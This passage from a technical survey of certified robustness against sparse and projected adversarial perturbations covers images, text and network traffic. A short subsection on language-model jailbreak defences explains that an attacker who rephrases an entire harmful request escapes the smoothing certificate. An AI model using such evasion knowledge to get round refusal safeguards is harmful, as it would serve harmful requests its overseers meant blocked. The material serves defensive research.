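| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 85.2% | 4 | 4 |
| ImageNet | 500 | 52.8% | 0 | 69 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 | 34 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 | 17 |

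Keeping more pixels makes the votes more accurate but puts altered pixels in more subsets, so the median certificate is largest at an intermediate k. At that k, the defence lowers accuracy only slightly on MNIST, where an ordinary convolutional network reaches about 99%. It lowers accuracy by about 15 percentage points on the other two datasets, where the undefended networks reach 93.0% and 76.2%.

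The median on ImageNet is low mostly because the classifier gets many images wrong without any attack. Among the images it classifies correctly with k = 1,000, the median certificate is 33 pixels, one below the limit. At least half of those images therefore have a vote share above 98%, although each vote uses only 2% of the pixels.

Levine and Feizi's figures for k = 500 imply that at least a quarter of images are guaranteed a correct label under any change to 63 pixels. Undefended networks do much worse. The attacks in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) together cut the accuracy of a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 to 15.0% with 20 altered pixels and to 2.0% with 50.

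Real attacks may have to alter many more pixels than the certificate covers. On MNIST, a gradient-free attack had to alter a median of 31 pixels to defeat the k = 45 classifier, compared with 9 for an undefended network. The certificate assumes that every subset containing an altered pixel switches to the wrong label, but altering one pixel among 45 often doesn't change the label.

### Improving on random subsets

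Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, certify a label as safe if its vote share exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2Δ. They prove that no certificate based only on these vote shares can cover more pixels, because if more pixels changed, the label could lose or tie the vote for some network with the same shares.

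Most of their practical gain comes from estimating the vote shares more accurately, using 100,000 subsets per image. With five altered pixels, certified accuracy rose from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet. If the correct label only has to be among the top three, the figures are 78.0% and 69.2%.

In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) divide the pixels into T separate groups without random draws and train one small network on each group. The networks then vote on the label. Each altered pixel can change at most one vote, so to change the winner an attacker must alter at least half as many pixels as the winner's lead in votes. The guarantee holds with certainty, and it also covers attackers who tamper with the same pixels in the training data. A run-off between the top two labels, which uses the scores of all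 the networks, raises the median certificate further.

| Method | MNIST: median certificate (accuracy) | CIFAR-10: median certificate (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Random subsets, Levine and Feizi | 8 (96.7%) | 7 (78.3%) |
| Random subsets, Jia and colleagues | 10 (93.1%) | 10 (64.7%) |
| Separate groups, Hammoudeh and Lowd | 12 (87.2%) | 13 (62.4%) |

The separate groups are also more accurate than random subsets at a median of 10 pixels, with 96.1% on MNIST and 75.0% on CIFAR-10. They need 115 network evaluations per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 100,000 for random subsets.

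An attacker can affect about the same share of votes with separate groups as with random subsets. With 115 groups of about nine pixels, 13 altered pixels can affect 11.3% of the votes, while random nine-pixel subsets give Δ = 10.9%. The advantage of separate groups probably comes from the run-off and from better votes, since each network always receives the same pixels and can specialise in them. Evenly spaced groups gave up to 15.6 points more certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than random groups, probably because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information.

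If the altered pixels must form a compact patch, the defender can choose subsets that are less likely to include any of them. For example, four adjacent columns of a 32×32 image contain 128 pixels. If the columns may wrap around the edge, they overlap a given 5×5 patch in only a quarter of their possible positions, whereas 128 random pixels include at least one from the patch 97% of the time. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020), ordinary randomized ablation certified no CIFAR-10 images against such patches when it kept 50 or more pixels, which follows from the formula because Δ is then above ½. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's comparison, the 2020 paper's patch defence certified 57.7% of CIFAR-10 images against 5×5 squares, while the best version of randomized ablation certified 36.4%. *CertMask* (2025) reports 75.5% robust accuracy against patches covering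 2% of the image, with 84.5% accuracy on unaltered images.

### Guarantees without subsets

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) gives a guarantee against sparse changes without relying on small subsets of pixels. It classifies an image by the nearest of many labelled boxes, each of which sets a range for every pixel. The distance to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, so altering one pixel changes the distance by at most 1. If the nearest box is at distance d₁ and the nearest box with another label is at distance d₂, altering fewer than (d₂ − d₁)/2 pixels cannot change the label.

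The method's median certificate on MNIST is 13 pixels, compared with 12 for Hammoudeh and Lowd's method. On Fashion-MNIST, it is 22, compared with 16 for Levine and Feizi's. But Pal and colleagues report that the boxes are hard to train on more complicated images.

Another approach is to verify a network that sees the whole image. To prove that an MNIST classifier is robust to five altered pixels, a verifier has to rule out a successful attack on each of about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of pixels. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) computes a bound on the network's output for a whole group of sets, and splits the group only if the bound is inconclusive. Its verifier proved robustness to five altered pixels in 87.2% of candidate cases for fully connected networks, taking 75 seconds on average, and in 85.9% for convolutional ones, taking 151 seconds. The strongest earlier verifier did so in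 42.5% and 61.4% of cases. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) had already made one such verifier about three times as fast on its hardest problems.

These results show that some networks resist sparse changes without discarding any input. But Deng and colleagues tested only 28×28 and 32×32 images, and the number of pixel sets grows quickly with image size. Voting over subsets, by contrast, has produced guarantees at ImageNet's resolution.

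### Why dense changes defeat the guarantee

The certificate depends on how many pixels are altered, not on how much each one changes. An ℓ∞ attack that shifts every pixel by one brightness step has ρ = d. Every subset then contains only altered pixels, so Δ = 1 and the label would need a vote share above 1.5, which is impossible. Choosing a smaller k does not help, because even with one pixel per vote, Δ is ρ/d and the guarantee ends once the attacker can alter half of the pixels.

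In the earlier calculation for fixed linear weights, keeping random pixels left the smallest successful ℓ∞ change about the same, so random subsets have no general filtering effect that could replace the missing certificate against dense attacks. A dense attack may still fail without a certificate.

The proof also fails for random subspaces that mix the pixels. In a Gaussian random subspace, altering one pixel almost certainly changes the classifier's input in every draw, so the corresponding Δ is already 1 at ρ = 1. The guarantee requires the attacker's changes to be sparse in the same coordinates that the defender samples. If the defender kept random frequencies instead of random pixels, the same proof would cover an attacker who can alter only a few frequencies. It would not cover a one-pixel change, because a single pixel contributes to every frequency.

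### Dropping words

In text, an attacker often has to make sparse changes, because replacing many words would alter the meaning. RanMASK, by Zeng and co-workers, hides random words and takes a vote. Here ρ is the number of replaced words. *MaskPure* (2024) gives its results on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. Hiding 40% of the words gave 96.2% accuracy and a median certificate of one word. Hiding 90% lowered accuracy to 91.1% but raised the median certificate to five words. Topic classification evidently tolerates losing most of the words much better than CIFAR-10 classification tolerates losing most of the pixels. *RobustMask* (2025) extends the method to systems that rank documents.

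Masking keeps every word in its place, so this certificate does not cover attackers who insert or remove words. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes words instead and closes the gaps. An original text and an edited one can then be reduced to the same sequence, even if their lengths differ. If the method deletes each word independently with probability q, it removes all r replaced words with probability qʳ, so Δ = 1 − qʳ. At q = 0.9 and r = 5, Δ is 0.41 and the vote share must exceed 0.91. *CERT-ED* (2024) extends the method from two labels to many.

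*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of the words from longer texts, which can usually spare more. It reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 200-word text with a vocabulary of 30,000, that corresponds to only about five more replaced words, because each additional one multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly a million.

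Attackers can still succeed by changing more words than the certified number. Wang and Jia tested classifiers that drop 80% of the words and found that an attacker who inserted or altered relatively many words could compromise a significant share of texts. The votes can help identify those words afterwards. An attacker can change only the votes of subsets that contain an altered word, so Wang and Jia score each word by how often subsets containing it vote for the final label. When they removed the highest-scoring 10% of words from attacked film reviews, the label changed in 98% of cases.

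### Language models and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a language model give an answer it would normally refuse. SmoothLLM, by Robey and co-workers, changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the responses. Its original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes instead that the attack may still succeed with probability up to ε. This assumption is more plausible, but ε has to be estimated from known attacks, whereas Δ can be calculated by counting alone. The analysis also assumes that the attacker can't see the random changes or adapt to the responses to individual copies.

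*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) is closer to randomized ablation. It always keeps the tokens (words or parts of words) that give the prompt its structure and draws k of the others at random. It hides the rest by blocking the model's attention to them instead of replacing them with a mask symbol, because a model trained without mask symbols responds poorly to them. The count can cover only changes to the tokens subject to random drawing, since a changed structural token would appear in every sample.

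Dropping words also makes harmless requests harder to answer. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) therefore adds a step that repairs the disrupted prompt. It also gives a theoretical analysis that applies to smoothing defences in general.

A certificate based on the number of altered words suits attacks that add a short string to a harmful request. If the model refuses nearly all reduced versions of the plain request, a few extra words cannot change the majority vote. But the attacker usually writes the whole prompt and can rephrase the entire request. Nearly every word then differs from the plain request, so Δ is close to 1 and the certificate gives no protection.

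## Subspaces chosen from the data

Projecting onto a random subspace that mixes the pixels shrinks an image as much as it shrinks a typical perturbation, but a subspace fitted to the data can keep nearly all of the image. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) reports that the top 620 principal components of CIFAR-10 hold 99% of the variance. A random subspace of 620 dimensions would hold about 20%. A perturbation spread evenly over all 3,072 dimensions loses about 80% of its squared length when projected onto either subspace.

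For a two-label linear classifier with fixed weights w, projection multiplies the margin distance by

(fraction of the score kept) / (fraction of ‖w‖ kept).

For a random subspace this is about √(k/d), so the margin distance always shrinks. A subspace fitted to the data can increase the margin distance if much of w lies along directions in which the data vary little. The earlier filter that dropped the second of two coordinates increased it so much because it kept 75% of the score but only 10% of the length of w. If a CIFAR-10 classifier had equal weight on every component, keeping the top 620 would keep nearly all of the score but only 45% of the length of w, and the margin distance would roughly double.

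A projection followed by a classifier is itself a classifier of the full input, so projection can't provide robustness that was unavailable without it. It can only prevent training from producing a more fragile classifier.

### Top principal components

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, projected the data onto the top k principal components and trained a new classifier on the projected data. They reasoned that a component with variance λ needs a weight proportional to 1/√λ to influence the score as much as any other component. In a linear support vector machine trained on MNIST, many of the lowest-variance components did have large weights. The main exception was the first component, which had the largest weight because it lies close to the line between the class means.

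They also show that a linear transformation acts as a form of regularisation. A support vector machine minimises ½‖w‖² plus a penalty for training errors. If it trains on Bx instead of x and learns weights u, its weights on the original input are w = Bᵀu. For an invertible B, the first term then becomes

½ wᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹w.

(The paper has BBᵀ, which is correct when B is symmetric but not in general.) The transformation therefore penalizes weight in each direction separately. Dropping a component makes its penalty infinite. A softer option, which Bhagoji and colleagues call anti-whitening, multiplies component i by λᵢ^(c/2), so the penalty on a weight wᵢ is wᵢ²/λᵢᶜ.

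The table gives the share of MNIST images on which attacks succeeded. The support vector machine used 80 components, and the fully connected neural network used 40. The adaptive attacks accounted for the projection.

| Classifier and attack | ℓ2 budget | No projection | Top components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, transferred | 0.5 | 99% | 2% |
| Support vector machine, adaptive | 0.5 | 99% | 20% |
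| Network, adaptive Carlini–Wagner | 1.0 | 65% | 29.5% |
| Network, adaptive Carlini–Wagner | 1.5 | 90% | 64% |

Accuracy without an attack fell by less than one percentage point in both cases. The gain for the support vector machine is large and remains under an adaptive attack. The gain for the network is modest, with the budget needed to make it misclassify 90% of images rising from 1.5 to 2.16. A convolutional network gained only slightly, perhaps because the projection removes local detail that its filters use.

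Anti-whitening worked about as well as dropping components, even though it discards no direction in which the data vary. Under a single-step gradient attack with a budget of 1.5, it cut the attack's success rate against the network from 72% to 34%, compared with 39% when keeping only the top 40 components, and it left ordinary accuracy slightly higher (97.3% compared with 96.7%). The benefit seems to come from penalising the use of low-variance directions, which ordinary regularisation also does to some extent. The trade-off curve for the support vector machine uses only one regularisation strength, so we can't tell how much of the gain a stronger ℓ2 penalty would have produced.

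### JPEG compression

JPEG compression discards directions without computing principal components. It divides an image into small blocks, writes each block as a sum of cosine waves, and rounds the coefficients, usually more coarsely at high frequencies, so many small coefficients become zero. This resembles a projection onto low frequencies, but the rounding is non-linear and the waves it removes depend on the image.

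In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) tested whether compression brings adversarial images back towards natural ones. They attacked OverFeat, an ImageNet network with 58% accuracy, with the fast gradient sign method. When the attack changed each coordinate by one brightness step, accuracy fell to 23%, and compressing the attacked images raised it to 48%. With five steps, compression raised accuracy from 11% to 26%, and with ten, from 9% to 17%.

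Dziugaite and colleagues ran a control to test whether any disturbance of the right size would break a fragile perturbation. They took the change that JPEG compression makes to each attacked image, shuffled its entries at random and added the result to the attacked image. Accuracy fell from 23% to 7%, so the directions that JPEG removes matter as well as the size of the change, at least for small perturbations.

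However, the attacker computed every perturbation on the network without the compression step. An attacker could use the gradient approximation of Athalye and colleagues to get round that step. Pfrommer and colleagues cite a related case in which adaptive attacks later broke a defence that was designed against sparse changes and kept only the largest cosine coefficients.

### Smoothing inside the subspace

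Randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, can turn a projection into a defence with a guarantee. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the winning label has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the outcome. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 98% and 2%, this certified radius is about 1.0. More noise gives a larger radius, provided that the network can still recognise the image.

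Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, use projection so that they can add more noise. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of n coordinates has a length of about σ√n, which projection onto r dimensions reduces to about σ√r. If the projection preserves the image, σ can therefore rise by a factor of √(n/r) before the projected noise is as long as the original noise. They reduced each colour channel of CIFAR-10 from 1,024 dimensions to its top 200 components, which gives a factor of about 2.3. In practice, about half that factor worked well, so the noise in each remaining direction was only about 13% stronger than in the unprojected baseline.

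At a radius of 1.0, both methods could certify correct labels for about 35% of test images, but the projected classifier was 65% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 50% for the baseline. At very small radii the baseline did better, because projection loses some detail.

Pfrommer and colleagues describe the certified region more fully. Let U be a matrix whose p columns are the top principal components. Their method computes Uᵀx, adds noise to those p numbers, maps the result back to a full-size image, and classifies it with a network that they have usually fine-tuned on projected images. If smoothing certifies a radius R in the p-dimensional space, the label is safe under every perturbation with

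‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R.

This region is a cylinder. Its cross-section in the subspace is a ball of radius R, and it extends without limit in the other d − p directions because the classifier never receives the components of δ in those directions.

An unlimited cylinder has infinite volume, so they count only the part inside the cube of valid images, whose sides have length 1. They prove that its volume is at least

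π^(p/2)/Γ(p/2 + 1) · R^p · (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d−p),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The expression up to R^p is the volume of a p-dimensional ball. The last factor is a lower bound for the discarded directions, in which t measures how far x's projection is from the centre of the cube: it is the smallest ℓ∞ distance from the centre to any point with the same projection as x. The bound holds for R up to ½ − t, and a smaller radius than the certified one sometimes gives a better bound.

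| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Median certified volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary smoothing | 87.8% | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ |
| CIFAR-10 | Projected, p = 450 | 85.8% | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ |
| SVHN | Ordinary smoothing | 92.6% | 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ |
| SVHN | Projected, p = 150 | 91.4% | 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸ |

The improvement in volume on CIFAR-10 is a factor of 10¹²⁰², but an ordinary ball in 3,072 dimensions would gain as much if its radius were multiplied by about 2.5. The projection also did not make the classifier harder to fool within the subspace, where the certified radii were similar to those of ordinary smoothing. This is probably because both networks were trained on noisy images. In a linear model, such noise acts like an ℓ2 penalty, which discourages large weights on low-variance components and leaves less for the projection to remove.

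The cylinder and the volume bound hold for any p perpendicular unit vectors, including random ones. Using principal components instead of random vectors improves accuracy, because the network can still classify what they keep of each input.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested whether the discarded directions were dangerous by attacking an unprojected network using only the components outside the top 99% of the variance. This attack needed an ℓ∞ budget roughly four times as large to succeed about as often as ordinary projected gradient descent. An attacker can therefore exploit these components, which make up about 80% of the input dimensions, but less efficiently than the whole space. Part of the increase in budget arises because the perturbation must satisfy the pixel limits and stay in the subspace at the same time. The rest suggests that the most harmful directions lie at least partly among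 the components that the defence keeps.

### How much of an ℓ∞ perturbation survives

An ℓ2 certificate also covers ℓ∞ perturbations, but the conversion is usually expensive. A change of ε in each of n coordinates has length ε√n, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees only R/√n per coordinate. After a projection Π, only the surviving part matters. Awasthi and colleagues measure its greatest possible length with the ∞→2 norm,

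‖Π‖_(∞→2) = max ‖Πx‖₂ over all x with ‖x‖_∞ ≤ 1,

and the guarantee becomes R/‖Π‖_(∞→2).

For a projection of rank r, this norm lies between √r and √n. It is at least √r because a vector of random signs has an average squared length of r after projection, so some choice of signs gives at least that much. A subspace spanned by r pixels reaches this minimum. The norm also equals the largest ℓ1 norm of any unit vector in the subspace. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) shows that a small norm therefore requires every unit vector in the subspace to be sparse, in the sense of having a small ℓ1 norm.

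Low-rank subspaces of photographs usually fail this condition in pixel coordinates. A uniform change in brightness, scaled to unit length, has an ℓ1 norm of √n, so any subspace containing it has the worst possible value. Awasthi and colleagues therefore measure the perturbation in the coordinates of the discrete cosine transform, where a uniform change in brightness affects only one coordinate. They combine ordinary components with sparse ones and compute an upper bound on the norm, because the exact value is NP-hard to compute.

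For CIFAR-10, with 200 dimensions per colour channel, the bound on the projection's norm is 30.22. The smallest possible norm for 600 dimensions in total is 24.5, and the value without projection is 55.4. Projection onto a random subspace would have a norm of at least about 44, because a typical unit vector in the subspace has an ℓ1 norm of 0.8√n. The fitted subspace therefore lets through less of the worst ℓ∞ perturbation than a random one of the same size. It loses at most about 3.5% of the data's squared length. For a given ℓ2 radius, the change per coordinate covered by the guarantee is 83% larger than without projection.

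The guarantee covers perturbations that change each frequency coefficient by no more than a set limit. It does not cover every perturbation that keeps each pixel's change within the same limit, because raising every pixel of a 32×32 channel by one brightness step changes one coefficient by 32 steps. Awasthi and colleagues defend their choice by showing that large changes to single coefficients are visible even when every pixel changes only slightly.

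### A separate subspace for each class

A single subspace must contain the data of every class, so it also contains the directions from one class to another. If each of ten classes varied along 20 directions of its own, the shared subspace would have 200 dimensions. A method that treats the classes separately could be more selective.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, first ask when a robust classifier can exist. Suppose a classifier makes errors on at most a fraction η of inputs, even under ℓ2 perturbations of size ε. They prove that at least one class then has at least a fraction 1 − η of its inputs in a region of volume at most C·exp(−nε). Here n is the number of input coordinates and C is the volume of all inputs that get that class's label. They also prove that a robust classifier exists if each class is concentrated in its own region and rarely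 produces inputs within 2ε of another class's region. These theorems support using the structure of the data, but they don't show that a projection will find the robust classifier.

For data on several low-dimensional subspaces, they do construct one. It tries to rebuild the input x from a few training examples sᵢ, by choosing coefficients c that minimise

‖c‖₁ + (λ/2)‖x − Σᵢ cᵢsᵢ‖².

An equivalent problem is to find the point d* closest to λx among all d with |sᵢ·d| ≤ 1 for every i. The examples for which |sᵢ·d*| = 1 are called active, and the classifier combines their labels, for instance by majority vote. The main theorem states that the active set stays the same for every input x′ with λx′ in the polyhedron

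F + V,

where F is the face of the allowed region that contains d*, and V is the cone of all non-negative combinations of the active examples, with the sign of sᵢ reversed where sᵢ·d* = −1.

Suppose the training set has two examples of different classes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and λ = 10. The allowed region for d is the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1. For the input (0.8, 0.05), λx is (8, 0.5), whose nearest point in the square is (1, 0.5), so only the first example is active. The label is then certain for every input whose first coordinate is at least 0.1 and whose second is between −0.1 and 0.1. The input's first coordinate can increase without limit and stay in this region, but its second reaches the edge after an increase of only 0.05.

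On MNIST images scaled to unit length, Pal and colleagues searched these polyhedra for perturbations that fool a network protected by randomized smoothing. Perturbations of length about 0.4 reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to below the 10% expected from guessing, while their own classifier could still recover the right label. This comparison favours their method because it considers only perturbations that their certificate covers. Smoothing also certifies some perturbations outside these polyhedra.

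The active set is stable for any training examples, but the labels are reliable only if the subspaces describe the classes well. Pal and colleagues assume that clean examples lie exactly on the subspaces, and they acknowledge that real datasets may not have this structure.

### Sparse components

In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (September 2025) compared ordinary principal components with sparse ones, which each use only a few pixels. The tasks were classifying MNIST digits and telling aeroplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They projected the images onto 100 to 200 components and trained a small fully connected network on the result. On MNIST, each sparse component kept about 5% of its weights, or about 39 pixels.

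Three of the four attacks were adaptive because they followed the gradient of the whole system, including the projection. The fourth, Square Attack, used only the output probabilities. On MNIST, a single-step attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.1 reduced accuracy to below 80% with ordinary components, but accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse ones. When the limit was 0.2, accuracy was still about 70% with sparse components and close to chance with ordinary ones. Sparse components also did better on the CIFAR-10 task, though their advantage under Square Attack was slight.

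For a linear classifier with weights u on the projected data Wx, the certified ℓ∞ radius is the score's margin divided by ‖Wᵀu‖₁. Sparse components may reduce this norm, as Steunou and colleagues argue, but sparsity alone does not guarantee it. In their formulation every component has unit length, so the squared entries of W add up to the number of components whether or not the components are sparse. Their ℓ2 argument is weaker because it relies on the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. That factor is 1 for ordinary principal components and can't be smaller for any other set of unit-length components. The measured ℓ2 advantage must therefore have another source, such as different weights in the trained network.

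The experiments show that one fitted subspace can be considerably more robust than another under adaptive attacks. They do not compare either subspace with a random projection or with a network that has no projection.

### A random control in intrusion detection

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, July 2026) compares a designed subspace with random ones of equal size. It uses language models to classify network traffic from lists of measured features. An attacker can directly set some of these features, such as packet sizes, but not others, such as the number of bytes a server returns. Attackers controlled 14 of 25, 25 of 82 or 27 of 83 features, depending on the dataset. Li's method adds smoothing noise only to the features attackers control and certifies the classifier against changes to them.

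In the fairest control, Li trained the models with noise on all features, then certified them with noise on either the attacker's features or an equal number of random ones. Across three datasets and two models, an average of 70.0% of inputs were correctly classified and certified with noise on the attacker's features, compared with 72.0% with noise on random features, averaged over ten draws. Results varied widely between cases, with the attacker's features doing 13 points better in one and 20 points worse in another.

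Training on noise in the designed subspace changed the results. In one case the model reached 76% with the designed subspace and 21% with a random one, but on the hardest dataset the same model reached 4% with the designed subspace and 70% with a random one. Li concludes that matching the training noise to the certification noise matters more than the choice of subspace.

This is a useful warning that a designed subspace can look effective for reasons unrelated to its design, but it doesn't show that random subspaces filter perturbations as well as fitted ones. Li chose the features by who controls them rather than by how the data vary, and confined the noise and the attacker to the subspace while the classifier still received every feature. The two averages also refer to different guarantees, because certifying 72% of inputs against changes to random features does not protect against an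 attacker who changes the others. These experiments also lack the control that the principal component defences need, which is a classifier retrained on a random subspace of equal dimension and attacked adaptively.

### What variance cannot identify

For every method here that discards directions, an attacker can still use the directions it keeps. Principal components are chosen without labels, so a kept component may have high variance but carry no information about the class, and the classifier may still depend on it. Directions that are shared across images and used for both classification and attack are especially hard to remove. Low-frequency attacks on ImageNet, which succeeded with 1/64 of the dimensions, would pass almost intact through a filter that keeps low frequencies.

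The discarded directions may also have been useful for classification. In the two-feature Gaussian example, the leading principal component lies almost entirely along the noisy first feature, so keeping only that component would discard the feature that made the classifier accurate. Photographs have the same problem, because their high frequencies also carry information about the class. Variance measures how much of the image lies along a direction, but a defender would also need to know how well that direction predicts the label and how easily an attacker can change the image along it.
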